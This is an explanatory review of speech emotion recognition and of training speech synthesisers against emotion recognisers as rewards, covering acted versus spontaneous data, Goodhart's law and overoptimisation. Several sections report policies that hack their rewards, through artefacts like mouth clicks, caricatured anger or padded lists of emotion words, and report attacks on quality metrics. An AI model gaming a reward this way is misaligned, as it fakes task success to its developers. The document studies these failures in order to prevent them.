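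People identified the intended tone in only 39 to 62 percent of the synthetic clips, depending on the synthesiser, compared with 71 percent of the original recordings. A conventional recogniser that used only sound still identified it in about half of the synthetic clips, so the tone was detectable. That recogniser had an advantage, though, because it had trained on ESD, the database that supplied the tones.

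In *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, Jing and Laban (2026) studied conflicts between words and voice that were not engineered. They rated the words and the voice of each recording separately for how positive, energetic and dominant they were, and measured conflict as the distance between the two ratings. In scripted emotional sentences, dialogue from the television series *Friends* and unscripted opinion videos, greater conflict raised the odds of an error when the model was given the audio.

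Classifiers that Jing and Laban trained on the same ratings did not have this problem, and if anything they seemed to do better when the voice and the words conflicted more. They may have learned, for example, that pleasant words in a harsh voice usually carry the label "anger". The voice and the words therefore seem to contain usable information that the language models combine badly. But the classifiers had labelled examples to learn from and the language models had only a prompt, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

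Short answers show why this matters outside the laboratory. In two of Michael and colleagues' calls, a patient answered "Some of the time", but the annotators heard frustration in only one of the answers. No system that reads only transcripts can tell these apart. Across 30 calls, patients gave 39 frustrated one-word answers, and each model caught only three or four of them from the transcripts. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 23 from the audio when prompted to listen to the delivery, but only 4 when the prompt didn't mention delivery. When prompted to listen to the delivery, it also wrongly flagged 77 of the 278 one-word answers that were not frustrated.

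### Telling the causes apart

A recogniser trained on acted data can fail outside the studio because it learned the wrong construct, because its training data covered too narrow a range of expression, or because it relies on accidental cues. Comparing its accuracy on an acted corpus and a spontaneous one is not enough to tell these causes apart.

A recogniser learns the wrong construct for a given use if its labels describe something other than what the user wants to detect. For example, a call centre may need to detect felt anger when the labels record portrayed anger. Clearer audio and more varied actors wouldn't fix this mismatch. To check for it, researchers need both observers' judgements and an independent record of the speakers' feelings, such as self-reports, for the same recordings. If the recogniser's scores correlate with the observers' judgements but not with the record of the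 speakers' feelings, it measures perceived rather than felt emotion.

The drops in accuracy above can't show how often recognisers mistake expression for feeling. Observers supplied the labels for Dupré and colleagues' spontaneous data and for Michael and colleagues' calls. Srivastava and colleagues asked their speakers to label the recordings themselves, but the speakers had been acting. The true rate of errors about felt emotion could therefore be considerably higher than these studies' figures suggest.

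A narrow range of expression is easier to test for, because researchers can keep the meaning of the labels fixed and vary only how strong or typical the expressions are. The CERT result comes closest to such a test. People could still recognise the subtle faces, so the labels were mostly reasonable, but the program couldn't recognise them. Researchers could also add mild expressions to the training data and change nothing else. If the narrow range caused the errors, most of the drop in accuracy should disappear.

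To test for accidental cues, researchers change the cue and keep the emotion the same, as in the tests with new speakers, triplets, conflicting words and a simulated telephone line. It also helps to train a classifier on the suspected cue alone. Michael and colleagues trained one on only the number of words in each turn. It identified frustration with 62.3 percent accuracy in the acted turns and 58.0 percent in the real calls. Guessing would give 50 percent, so a recogniser that scores 65 percent on such data may have learned very little about voices.

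Even with these checks, acted and natural corpora differ in ways unrelated to acting. *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026) lists background noise, a greater variety of speakers and a large majority of neutral or weakly emotional speech among the difficulties of natural recordings. Averaging the accuracy for each emotion separately, as Michael and colleagues did for their two classes, corrects part of the imbalance. The imaginary product that recognised 90 percent of happy faces and 30 percent of the rest would then score 40 percent on both of Dupré and colleagues' sets. But if a class has only three videos, its accuracy can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent, which makes the average very unstable.

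The cleanest way to compare acted and real reactions would be to record the same people in the same room with the same microphone, once while acting and once while reacting to something real, and ask them afterwards what they felt. The SASE-FE face database follows part of this design, with posed and film-induced expressions from the same people. Without such recordings, a developer who sees even a large drop in accuracy from acted to real data will be unsure what to fix.

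Spontaneous recordings can also be the wrong training data. *Unrequited Emotions* points out that researchers often build systems for people to talk to using recordings of people talking to each other, although people express themselves more subtly to chatbots. A recogniser trained on real arguments between friends could still miss the irritation of someone talking to a machine.

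## Why maximising a classifier's score changes what it measures

Researchers choose the recordings when they test a recogniser, but when they use it as a reward, the policy produces the recordings and training makes the high-scoring ones more common. Suppose a recogniser wrongly classifies a certain buzzing sound as happy speech with high confidence. If one test clip in a million contains the buzz, the error has no visible effect on accuracy, but a policy that happens to produce the buzz may learn to add it to every sentence. A recogniser could therefore do well on spontaneous speech from new speakers and still be a bad reward.

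The same applies to chatbots. Developers mostly judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of output pairs it ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that this figure can mislead if the benchmark's outputs differ from the policy's own, which are the only ones the reward model scores during the policy's training.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of a policy optimised against it. They trained ten reward models on preference data with different shares of the labels flipped. They then treated each model in turn as the ground truth and used it to judge policies optimised against the other nine. The rank correlation between accuracy and policy quality was 0.61 for reinforcement learning and 0.75 for best-of-n sampling, in which the system generates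 n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Accuracy therefore has some predictive value, but reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced policies of quite different quality. For reinforcement learning, accuracy predicted quality better when the test pairs included highly ranked outputs, probably because a trained policy produces mostly those.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The better-known version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

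Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four variants. Regressional Goodhart occurs when the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, so that selecting for high scores also selects for noise; *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves beyond the range in which the measure and the goal were related. Causal Goodhart occurs when the two correlate but the measure doesn't influence the goal, so raising the measure leaves the goal unchanged. In adversarial Goodhart, someone games the measure.

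### Anger on a single scale

An invented example shows how this can happen to an anger recogniser. Suppose that vocal intensity is a single number, x. Neutral speech averages 0, acted anger 3 and spontaneous anger 1, and each has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of neutral and acted clips. The best classifier for this data has log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of anger divided by the probability of neutral) of

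$$\frac{x^2}{2} - \frac{(x-3)^2}{2} = 3x - 4.5$$

It classifies 93 percent of new neutral and acted clips correctly, and gives these probabilities:

| Voice | x | Log-odds | Probability of anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical neutral | 0 | −4.5 | 0.01 |
| Typical spontaneous anger | 1 | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| Typical acted anger | 3 | 4.5 | 0.99 |
| Caricature | 5 | 10.5 | more than 0.9999 |

The classifier labels a clip angry if x is above 1.5, so it misses 69 percent of spontaneous anger. Recognisers have this narrow-range problem even without any optimisation.

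Using the score as a reward adds another problem, because the score keeps rising with intensity, even beyond what a human voice can reach. The log-odds rise by 3 for every unit of intensity. If the reward is the log-probability of anger instead, it rises by 3(1 − p) per unit, where p is the current probability. That amount shrinks quickly but is always above zero. The classifier learned which side of 1.5 angry clips fall on, and its training data had no examples of voices too intense to sound angry. Only about 2 percent of the acted clips are above 5, and those are also labelled "angry".

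Many neural networks share this property. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into regions and computes a linear function in each. Scaling an input up far enough moves it into a region that continues forever, where the scores behave like 3x − 4.5. Hein and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition, the network's confidence in some class then approaches 100 percent for almost any starting input. Real recordings have a maximum amplitude, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. In a radial basis function network, by contrast, scores depend on the distance to the training examples, and far from all of them a recogniser with five emotions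 would give each about 20 percent.

A policy can also raise its reward without exaggerating. Let z be the loudness of an acoustic artefact, such as a click, that no training clip contains. The log-odds are now

$$3x + wz - 4.5$$

where w is the weight the classifier gives the artefact. Each training clip changes w by an amount proportional to z, which is always 0, so w keeps the random value it had before training. Suppose that value is 2. A voice with the intensity of spontaneous anger (x = 1) and an artefact of 3 has log-odds of 4.5, the same as typical acted anger. Even a neutral voice gets there with an artefact of 4.5. The test clips contain no artefacts either, so accuracy stays at 93 percent whatever w is. If w were negative, the click would lower the reward, but real audio has a great many such features and the policy needs only one with a useful sign.

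*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves a similar result for small networks. If the training data vary only in some directions, the trained network remains sensitive to the others. According to *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023), this sensitivity barely changes from its random starting value. Smaller starting weights, or a penalty on large weights, reduce it.

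The third possible result is that the policy's output matches the labels exactly. It produces voices with an average intensity of 3 and no artefacts, which sound like an actor portraying anger. That may be what the developer wants for an audiobook, but the typical voice is two standard deviations too intense for a simulated caller in staff training. Listeners who judge only whether the voice sounds angry would probably not notice a problem.

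Caricature and artefact are both cases of extremal Goodhart. Faithfully producing the wrong construct isn't really a Goodhart effect, because the score measured the wrong thing before anyone optimised it.

The artefact has nothing to do with acting, because its weight never depended on the labels. The wrong construct, in this example, comes entirely from the acted labels. Acted labels also make the caricature worse but are not its only cause, because a classifier trained on neutral speech and spontaneous anger would have log-odds of x − 0.5, which also rise without limit, though only a third as fast as with acted labels.

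### Features that occur together

Angry actors tend to be loud, fast and high-pitched together, but a policy can change one of these features without the others. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat this as a causal inference problem. A reward model has to predict what people would prefer if one feature of an output changed and the rest stayed the same. Observed preferences can support such a prediction if every combination of the relevant features has some chance of appearing in the data, a condition they call latent positivity. For example, answers that are both complete and concise are rare, so it is hard to learn how much people value each quality separately.

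To test the effect, they used a data set that scores chatbot answers for truthfulness and for following instructions. They generated preferences from a known formula, one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and varied how strongly the two qualities correlated in the training data. They then measured the reward models' accuracy on new pairs with the same correlation, and on pairs where the correlation was negative:

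| Correlation in training data | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same correlation | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy, negative correlation | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

An ordinary test set would barely have revealed the problem, since accuracy on similar data fell by less than two points. When the two qualities differed, the models trained on highly correlated data scored not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. The correlation between the qualities across the whole data set is 0.63, so this isn't an unusual case.

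Policy training alone can cause the same kind of shift, because it favours whichever feature raises the score most easily. If a corpus contains only intense anger and calm neutral speech, a classifier trained on it cannot distinguish anger from intensity, and a policy can score highly through intensity alone. Such a corpus lacks controlled anger and excited speech without anger. Corpora that record each emotion at several intensities, such as CREMA-D and RAVDESS, supply some of these missing combinations. More data like the original corpus would also help in principle, but very slowly, and only if anger and intensity were not perfectly correlated in it.

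Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found a more severe failure when the data lacked some combinations of prompt type and judging standard. They trained reward models on two groups of simulated annotators, one judging helpfulness on ordinary requests and the other judging harmlessness on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. When the models had to apply either standard to the other group's prompts, their accuracy was just under 55 percent. Accuracy improved as the researchers mixed the prompts between the groups.

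### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, provided the classic measurement of how far optimisation can go before it does harm. Human labels were too expensive for this, so they used a large "gold" reward model as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, on which they trained smaller proxy reward models, and they then optimised policies against the proxies. They expressed the distance from the starting model as d, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The gold score followed one formula for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

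$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Here a describes the initial improvement and b describes how strongly further optimisation counteracts it. (The original symbols are α and β, but β already stands for the penalty here.) With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the best-of-n score rises to 1.25 at d = 2.5 and returns to zero at d = 5. The peak corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 outputs. The return to zero would require about 200 billion outputs, so best-of-n sampling rarely reaches it.

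Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held at n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, and more training data gave better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

Noise alone can't explain the fall in true quality. If the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, average quality rises by half a point for each extra point of score and never falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart.

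The gold model both supplied the labels and judged the results, so these curves don't measure any mismatch between the labels and what people want, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton acknowledge. In a similar experiment on anger, with a perfect judge of acted anger as the gold standard, the gold score would fall if the policy produced caricatures or artefacts, but it would be perfect if the policy faithfully reproduced acted anger instead of genuine anger.

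They also calculated, under simplifying assumptions, that collecting fresh labels at k points during training should add about b·d·log k to the final gold score. Acted labels can't be refreshed this way because a synthetic clip has no speaker to instruct. New labels would have to come from listeners and would describe perceived emotion.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact formula may not matter much.

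Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far to optimise given the amount of data. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$$

The limit on divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles that logarithm but raises the achievable improvement by only about 41 percent. The formula fitted the results of experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model well, but here too the gold model supplied the labels. A million more acted clips might let a developer optimise further towards acted anger, but they would not bring the policy any closer to spontaneous anger.

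### When a KL penalty helps

The usual defence against overoptimisation is the KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from the starting model. In the anger example, suppose that the starting model produces neutral speech and the reward is the classifier's log-odds. The best policy under the penalty then produces speech with an average intensity of 3/β, or 1/β if the classifier learned from spontaneous anger:

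| β | Acted labels | Spontaneous labels |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 2 |

When the penalty β is 1, the policy exactly reproduces the angry speech in the training data. A weaker penalty exaggerates the anger. With β at 3, the policy would produce spontaneous anger from acted labels, but a developer who has only acted recordings has no reason to choose that value, especially since the classifier would give the typical output a probability of 0.18.

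A log-probability reward gives less incentive to exaggerate, because raising intensity from 3 to 5 on the scale adds only 0.011 to the reward. The most common intensity would be about 2.3 with β at 0.1 and about 3.0 with β at 0.01. A developer who uses this reward with a modest penalty is therefore more likely to end up with the wrong construct than with exaggeration.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) states that the penalty generally limits how much the policy changes, not the direction of the change. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early. At a given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

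The penalty can do harm if the starting model is worse than the model training would otherwise produce. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studied policies rewarded by an automatic checker that accepts some wrong answers. In one experiment, training was already reducing the share of wrong answers among those the checker accepted. Raising β to 0.3 pulled the policy back towards the starting model's mix of right and wrong answers and cut accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 percent. Some developers have dropped the penalty altogether when training models to reason, according to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

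The penalty is more useful against artefacts. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) explains that the best penalised policy never produces an output that the starting model could not. If the reward is either 0 or 1, no output can become more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as before. A click that the starting model produces once in a million clips would remain extremely rare with β at 1, but could appear in about 2 percent of clips with β at 0.1.

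How well the penalty works also depends on how extreme the reward model's errors are. Suppose the starting model produces an output that the reward overrates by 1,000 points once in a million times. A policy that produces it once in a hundred times gains about 10 points on average, at a KL divergence of less than 0.1, compared with 4.5 for moving from neutral speech to acted anger in the earlier example. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not very rare, some policies can get unlimited reward while staying close to the starting model and being no better than it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also finds that the tail of the error determines whether optimising a measure too far is useless or harmful.

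Kwa and colleagues showed that relaxing the penalty leads to ever better results if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. The two language reward models they examined seemed to be light-tailed. An emotion reward that is a log-probability also avoids the extreme case, because it can't exceed zero. Independence is harder to satisfy, and they think real reward models violate it. The anger example violates it too, because the score overrates a voice more the further its intensity goes beyond real anger.

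Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, replaced independence with a weaker assumption, that the reward and the true quality have a correlation of r across the starting model's outputs. They proved that

$$\text{true gain} \geq \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{reward gain} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

with both gains in standard deviations. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is another measure of distance from the starting model, and it punishes outputs that the starting model rarely produces much more heavily than KL does. In the anger example, moving the average intensity from 0 to 3 gives a KL divergence of 4.5 and a χ² of about 8,100. If r is 0.8, a move of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.27 standard deviations, while a move of 1.5 guarantees nothing.

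In Laidlaw and colleagues' chatbot experiment, the true reward was 16.4 for the starting model and 9.2 after training without a penalty. It was 16.8 with the best KL penalty and 16.9 with the best χ² penalty, a small difference given how much the results varied between runs. To use the guarantee, a developer must know r, the score's correlation with the quality they want, but a test set of acted clips only gives the correlation with acted anger.

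## Training models against an emotion recogniser

Training a speech system against an emotion recogniser means using the recogniser's score to update the system's parameters. Developers have found several ways to do this since 2021. The newer methods give the system more information about the recogniser, which also makes the recogniser's mistakes easier to exploit.

### From a score to a gradient

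Liu and colleagues used policy gradient, which needs nothing from the recogniser except the reward. The speech system reads a text x and produces speech y. Training then moves the system's parameters, θ, in the direction

$$R \, \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where R is the reward and the rest of the formula is the direction that makes y more probable. The system becomes more likely to repeat what it has just done, and a higher reward makes the change larger. The method is crude, because each batch of 20 utterances gets a single reward. If 13 of them pass as happy, training reinforces the other seven just as strongly.

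Liu and colleagues warned that a system trained this way could earn a high reward in an unexpected way and stop sounding natural. They therefore alternated between training it to raise the reward and training it to imitate the ESD recordings. In the final test, a recogniser identified the intended emotion in 82.8 percent of the system's speech, compared with 73.8 and 78.2 percent for two competing systems. Listeners judged only the emotional expression, so the study can't show whether the speech stayed natural.

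Group-relative methods generate several versions of a sentence and compare them. *EMORL-TTS* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) generated 16 at a time. A version earned 5 points if the recogniser's top choice was the requested emotion and −1 if it wasn't. Training then subtracts the group's average from each reward. If 4 of the 16 versions succeed, the average is 0.5, so training makes those four more likely with a weight of 4.5 and the others less likely with a weight of 1.5. Once the requested emotion is the top choice, exaggerating it doesn't increase this reward. Users can also ask for weak, medium or strong emotion, and another reward is lower if the emotion is stronger than requested.

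Other developers have changed the judge or the task. *RLAIF-SPA* (2025) uses an audio language model to assess emotion and prosody, and adds a reward for speech that a transcription program can transcribe accurately. *Sequential Trajectories and Simultaneous Blending* (2026) applies group-relative training to requests for two emotions at once.

Gao and colleagues took a more direct route with differentiable reward optimisation (DiffRO), in which gradients pass from the recogniser into the speech system. Their system first writes a sequence of speech tokens, numbered codes that each stand for a short stretch of sound, and two further models turn the tokens into audio. The reward model reads the tokens directly. With τ for the token sequence, the gradient is

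$$\nabla_\theta R = \frac{\partial R}{\partial \tau} \cdot \frac{\partial \tau}{\partial \theta}$$

The first factor describes how the reward would change if the tokens changed slightly, and the second describes how the tokens would change if the parameters changed slightly. Policy gradient uses only whether an utterance succeeded or failed, while DiffRO also uses the recogniser's gradient, which indicates which parts of the utterance to change and in which direction.

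Choosing a token is all-or-nothing, so it has no useful gradient. DiffRO gets around this with Gumbel-Softmax, which replaces the single choice with a weighted mixture of tokens. The weight of token i is

$$w_i = \frac{e^{(\log p_i + g_i)/T}}{\sum_j e^{(\log p_j + g_j)/T}}$$

where $p_i$ is the token's probability, $g_i$ is random noise and T is a temperature. If there are two tokens and their noisy scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one gets 62 percent of the weight at a temperature of 2 and 88 percent at 0.5. Lower temperatures therefore come closer to a real choice.

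A reward based on tokens can change a lot without much change in the sound. In one experiment, Gao and colleagues trained the policy to produce poor sound quality, with a target of 2 on a five-point scale. The reward model estimated the quality at 2.20 from the policy's tokens, but at 3.47 after the researchers turned those tokens into audio and back into tokens. The stages that turn tokens into audio had been trained on clean recordings and removed much of the noise, so listeners would not hear most of what the policy had learned.

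### Mouth clicks and harsh plosives

Wang and colleagues found that a policy trained with DiffRO also learned tricks that listeners could hear. It produced unnatural mouth clicks and harsh plosives (the bursts of air in sounds such as "p" and "t"), which the reward model scored as emotional. They compared DiffRO with ordinary fine-tuning on emotional recordings and with their own method, Robust Reward Policy Optimization (RRPO). All the recordings came from one male Mandarin speaker, and human annotators had labelled each of the 10,000 utterances as angry, happy, sad, surprised or fearful. Twenty native speakers then rated ten test clips per emotion on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings with 95 percent intervals:

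| System | Emotion | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice 2, before this training | 3.27 ± 0.09 | 3.65 ± 0.06 |
| Fine-tuning | 3.52 ± 0.06 | 3.72 ± 0.07 |
| DiffRO | 3.65 ± 0.11 | 3.61 ± 0.13 |
| RRPO | 3.78 ± 0.08 | 3.81 ± 0.09 |

Compared with fine-tuning, DiffRO raised the emotion rating by 0.13 ± 0.13 and lowered naturalness by 0.11 ± 0.15. These margins assume that the two systems' ratings were independent. Reward hacking would produce this pattern, but the loss of naturalness could easily be chance. The difference in naturalness between RRPO and DiffRO is clearer, at 0.20 ± 0.16.

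Wang and colleagues don't report how often the clicks occurred or how much they raised the reward. Editing the clicks out of some clips and rescoring those clips would show how much the clicks had raised the reward. If the score stayed high, something else in the speech must have produced it.

### RRPO's three repairs

RRPO first retrains the reward model on the labelled recordings, with three changes meant to make it harder to exploit. The simplest is label smoothing, which lowers the target probability for the labelled emotion slightly below 1. With Wang and colleagues' settings, the target for an angry clip is 0.92 for anger and 0.02 for each of the other four emotions.

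Smoothing also changes the policy's reward, because RRPO's reward is the negative of the recogniser's loss. If we ignore the other two repairs, the reward peaks at −0.39, when the recogniser gives anger a probability of 0.92, and drops to −0.66 at 0.999. A policy that keeps making its anger easier to recognise therefore starts to lose reward, so smoothing is a fairly direct remedy for caricature.

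The researchers also mix recordings by overlaying a segment of one on up to half of another. They train the recogniser on both labels, weighted by the segment's length and energy. If a sad segment in an angry clip has a weight of 10 percent, the loss is 0.9 times the loss for "angry" plus 0.1 times the loss for "sad". A recogniser that has learned such gradual transitions should be less likely to change its prediction because of one small sound.

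The last change is adversarial training. For each clip, the researchers calculate which small change to the recogniser's internal representation, h, would increase the loss L fastest:

$$\delta = 0.5 \, \frac{\nabla_h L}{\|\nabla_h L\|}$$

They add this change and train the recogniser to give the right label anyway.

The repairs should reduce the reward a model can gain from artefacts and caricature, but they do not change the labels. If a recogniser had learned the wrong construct, such as acted instead of felt anger, the repairs would make it measure that construct more robustly.

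RRPO received the best ratings for both emotion and naturalness, but its advantage over DiffRO may not come from the repairs. Retraining also gave RRPO's reward model human labels for the voice the policy was learning to use. DiffRO's reward model apparently lacked this extra training, since its accuracy on IEMOCAP is 66.0 percent, the same figure Gao and colleagues reported for the original. Wang and colleagues did not test a reward model retrained on the same recordings without the repairs.

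### Accuracy as evidence of genuine emotion

Wang and colleagues argue that a reward model is harder to hack if it recognises emotion well in varied recordings. They therefore tested theirs on three other corpora, adding one repair at a time:

| Reward model | IEMOCAP (English) | MER2023 (Mandarin) | ESD (Mandarin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffRO | 66.0% | 50.9% | 64.4% |
| With label smoothing | 66.8% | 51.4% | 72.8% |
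| With mixing as well | 69.1% | 52.7% | 82.3% |
| With adversarial training as well (RRPO) | 68.0% | 54.8% | 81.7% |

They conclude that the reward model learned fundamental features of emotion that don't depend on language, and that the policy therefore had to learn "the complex features of genuine emotions". The table can't support the second claim. IEMOCAP and ESD both contain acted speech, so a recogniser could classify both perfectly and still miss the anger of a caller who is trying to stay polite. The improvement was also only two points on IEMOCAP, but much larger on ESD, where the speech is Mandarin like the training data.

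High accuracy is also weak evidence against hacking. In *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?*, Alavi and Williamson (2026) tested four programs that predict how listeners would rate sound quality. They trained attackers to make small changes to recordings, and counted a hack when the predicted rating rose by more than 0.3 points while at least one independent measure got worse. The attackers succeeded on 90 percent of utterances for one program, NISQA, and 6 percent for another, UTMOS. The programs' accuracy on familiar data did not predict which ones were hacked more often. These programs learned from listeners' ratings of sound quality, so reward hacking doesn't require acted labels.

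Access to gradients probably makes hacking easier. Against another of the programs, SSL-MOS, an attack that used its gradients succeeded on almost every utterance, compared with 23 percent for attackers that had only the score. The two attacks altered the sound in different ways, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but the result fits Wang and colleagues' view that DiffRO's precise gradients amplify a reward model's flaws. Success also depends partly on chance. Five attackers that differed only in their random starting point had success rates from 0 to 38 percent against the same fixed program, so a policy might learn mouth clicks in one training run but not in the next.

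Alavi and Williamson also tried a repair similar to RRPO's adversarial training, retraining SSL-MOS three times on successful attacks. Afterwards, attacks made through a different audio codec succeeded 13 percent of the time, up from 6.5, and the model agreed less with human ratings on unfamiliar data. It still worked better as a reward. A speech-enhancement system trained against the original model lost 0.23 points on PESQ, a standard quality measure, while one trained against the repaired model lost 0.03. The attacks were mild and nobody listened to the results, but this suggests that a repair can help in training without making a reward model robust in general.

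### Emotion that recognisers miss

A recogniser can also give a low score to speech that people find clearly emotional. In *On the Emotion Understanding of Synthesized Speech*, Ge, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned emotion2vec on human recordings and tested it on TESS, an acted corpus with seven emotions. It classified 99.6 percent of the human recordings correctly, but only 15.3 percent of synthetic versions of the same sentences, close to the roughly 14 percent expected from guessing. Four annotators had already removed the synthetic clips that did not clearly convey the target emotion. They knew which emotion to listen for, which probably made them more lenient, but the clips did contain usable cues, because a version of emotion2vec trained on synthetic speech classified 91.8 percent of them correctly.

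Ge and colleagues traced most of the problem to the speech tokens. When CosyVoice 2 rebuilt a recording from the tokens of the original human speech, accuracy stayed at 84 percent. When its language model generated the tokens from text, accuracy fell to about 30 percent, or 50 percent after the annotators removed unclear clips. DiffRO applies its reward at this token-generation stage, but its reward model was trained on tokens from human recordings. DiffRO could therefore push a policy away from convincing speech just because the tokens differ from those in the reward model's training data.

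The EMORL-TTS results show that this doesn't always happen. Before group-relative training, the recogniser identified the intended emotion in 81 percent of Li and colleagues' synthetic clips and listeners identified it in 76 percent. Afterwards, the figures were 88 and 89 percent. The 30 listeners' average quality rating hardly changed, from 4.92 to 4.94 out of 5. The training also included rewards for intensity and emphasis, so the emotion reward may not account for all of the improvement. But this is fairly good evidence that training against a recogniser can improve perceived emotion without making speech sound worse, at least when the reward stops rising once the recogniser classifies the emotion correctly.

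### Emotion and intelligibility

*HPRO* warns that emotion rewards can make speech hard to understand, because the same tokens carry both the words and the emotion. It splits the tokens into a content stream and a style stream, then applies emotion rewards to the style stream and a speech-recognition reward to the content stream to keep the words intelligible.

The researchers tested this by removing rewards. With all the rewards, a transcription program got 4.0 percent of words wrong. The error rate was 3.8 percent without the emotion rewards and 13.6 percent without the content rewards. The last result shows that emotion rewards can badly damage speech when the model isn't also rewarded for getting the words right.

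However, the damaged speech did not score as more emotional. Its EMO-SIM score, which measures similarity to a reference recording, was 0.584, compared with 0.637 for the version trained without any emotion rewards. The policy may have raised its reward in ways that other measures of emotion don't detect. EMO-SIM also depends strongly on the words, so the garbled words may have lowered the score even if the emotion was right. Listener ratings could have settled this, but listeners did not rate these versions.

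The full system had a much smaller trade-off. Its word error rate was 0.2 percentage points higher than that of the version without emotion rewards, and its EMO-SIM was 0.672. A simulated version of DiffRO, which kept the content reward, also did reasonably well, with a word error rate of 4.35 percent and an EMO-SIM of 0.662. The official DiffRO code was not public, so the original might behave differently.

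Word errors can also be misleading when a system is trained to laugh. *GLM-TTS Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward for texts that contain words such as "ha ha". The system earns a point if a detector detects laughter and the transcription program outputs nothing, so it cannot earn the point by reading "ha ha" aloud. Raising the weight of this reward from 2 to 10 increased an automatic emotion score from 0.64 to 0.72 and the transcription error rate from 2.86 to 3.06 percent. Some of the extra errors may be laughter that the program correctly left out of the transcript.

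### Surplus emotion words

*AffectGPT-R1* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train an emotion recogniser that describes the emotions of a person in a video clip without a fixed set of labels. The reward compared the model's words with a list written by human annotators and treated synonyms as the same answer. The model learned to give long lists of emotion words, because the reward did not penalise repeating an emotion in other words and every additional emotion was another chance to match the annotators' list.

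To discourage this, Lian and colleagues multiplied the reward by a penalty whenever the model listed more words than the annotators had. With n words from the model and k from the annotators, they tried

$$\frac{1}{n-k+1}, \qquad \frac{k}{n} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\log k}{\log n}$$

If the annotators gave three words and the model gives six, the three penalties reduce the reward to 25, 50 and 61 percent of its original value. The logarithmic version, which Lian and colleagues describe as the most lenient, is the harshest when the annotators gave only one word. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so a single extra word removes the whole reward.

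All three penalties stopped the long lists. The model scored 68.4 on the benchmark without a penalty and between 67.4 and 68.1 with one. An earlier model trained without reinforcement learning scored 62.5. The surplus words therefore account for at most about one point of the six-point improvement. The hack exploited the scoring rule, so it would have worked just as well with perfect labels.

### What acting may have contributed

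No published experiment appears to have varied only whether a reward model learned from acted or spontaneous speech. *Emotion-Aligned Generation in Diffusion Text to Speech Models via Preference-Guided Optimization* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. They fine-tuned their reward model on about 55,000 clips from MSP-Podcast, then used it to train a speech system on ESD's acted sentences. Twenty listeners gave the system 4.28 out of 5 for emotion and 3.94 for naturalness. The best scores among the other systems were 3.79 and 3.63.

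Training the reward model on podcasts may have helped, but the rival systems differed in many other ways, and Shi and colleagues did not train a second reward model on acted speech. When they replaced their reward model with a general-purpose audio model, EMO-SIM fell from 99.2 to 95.8 percent. The two models differ in how well they recognise emotion as well as in their training data, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the podcasts.

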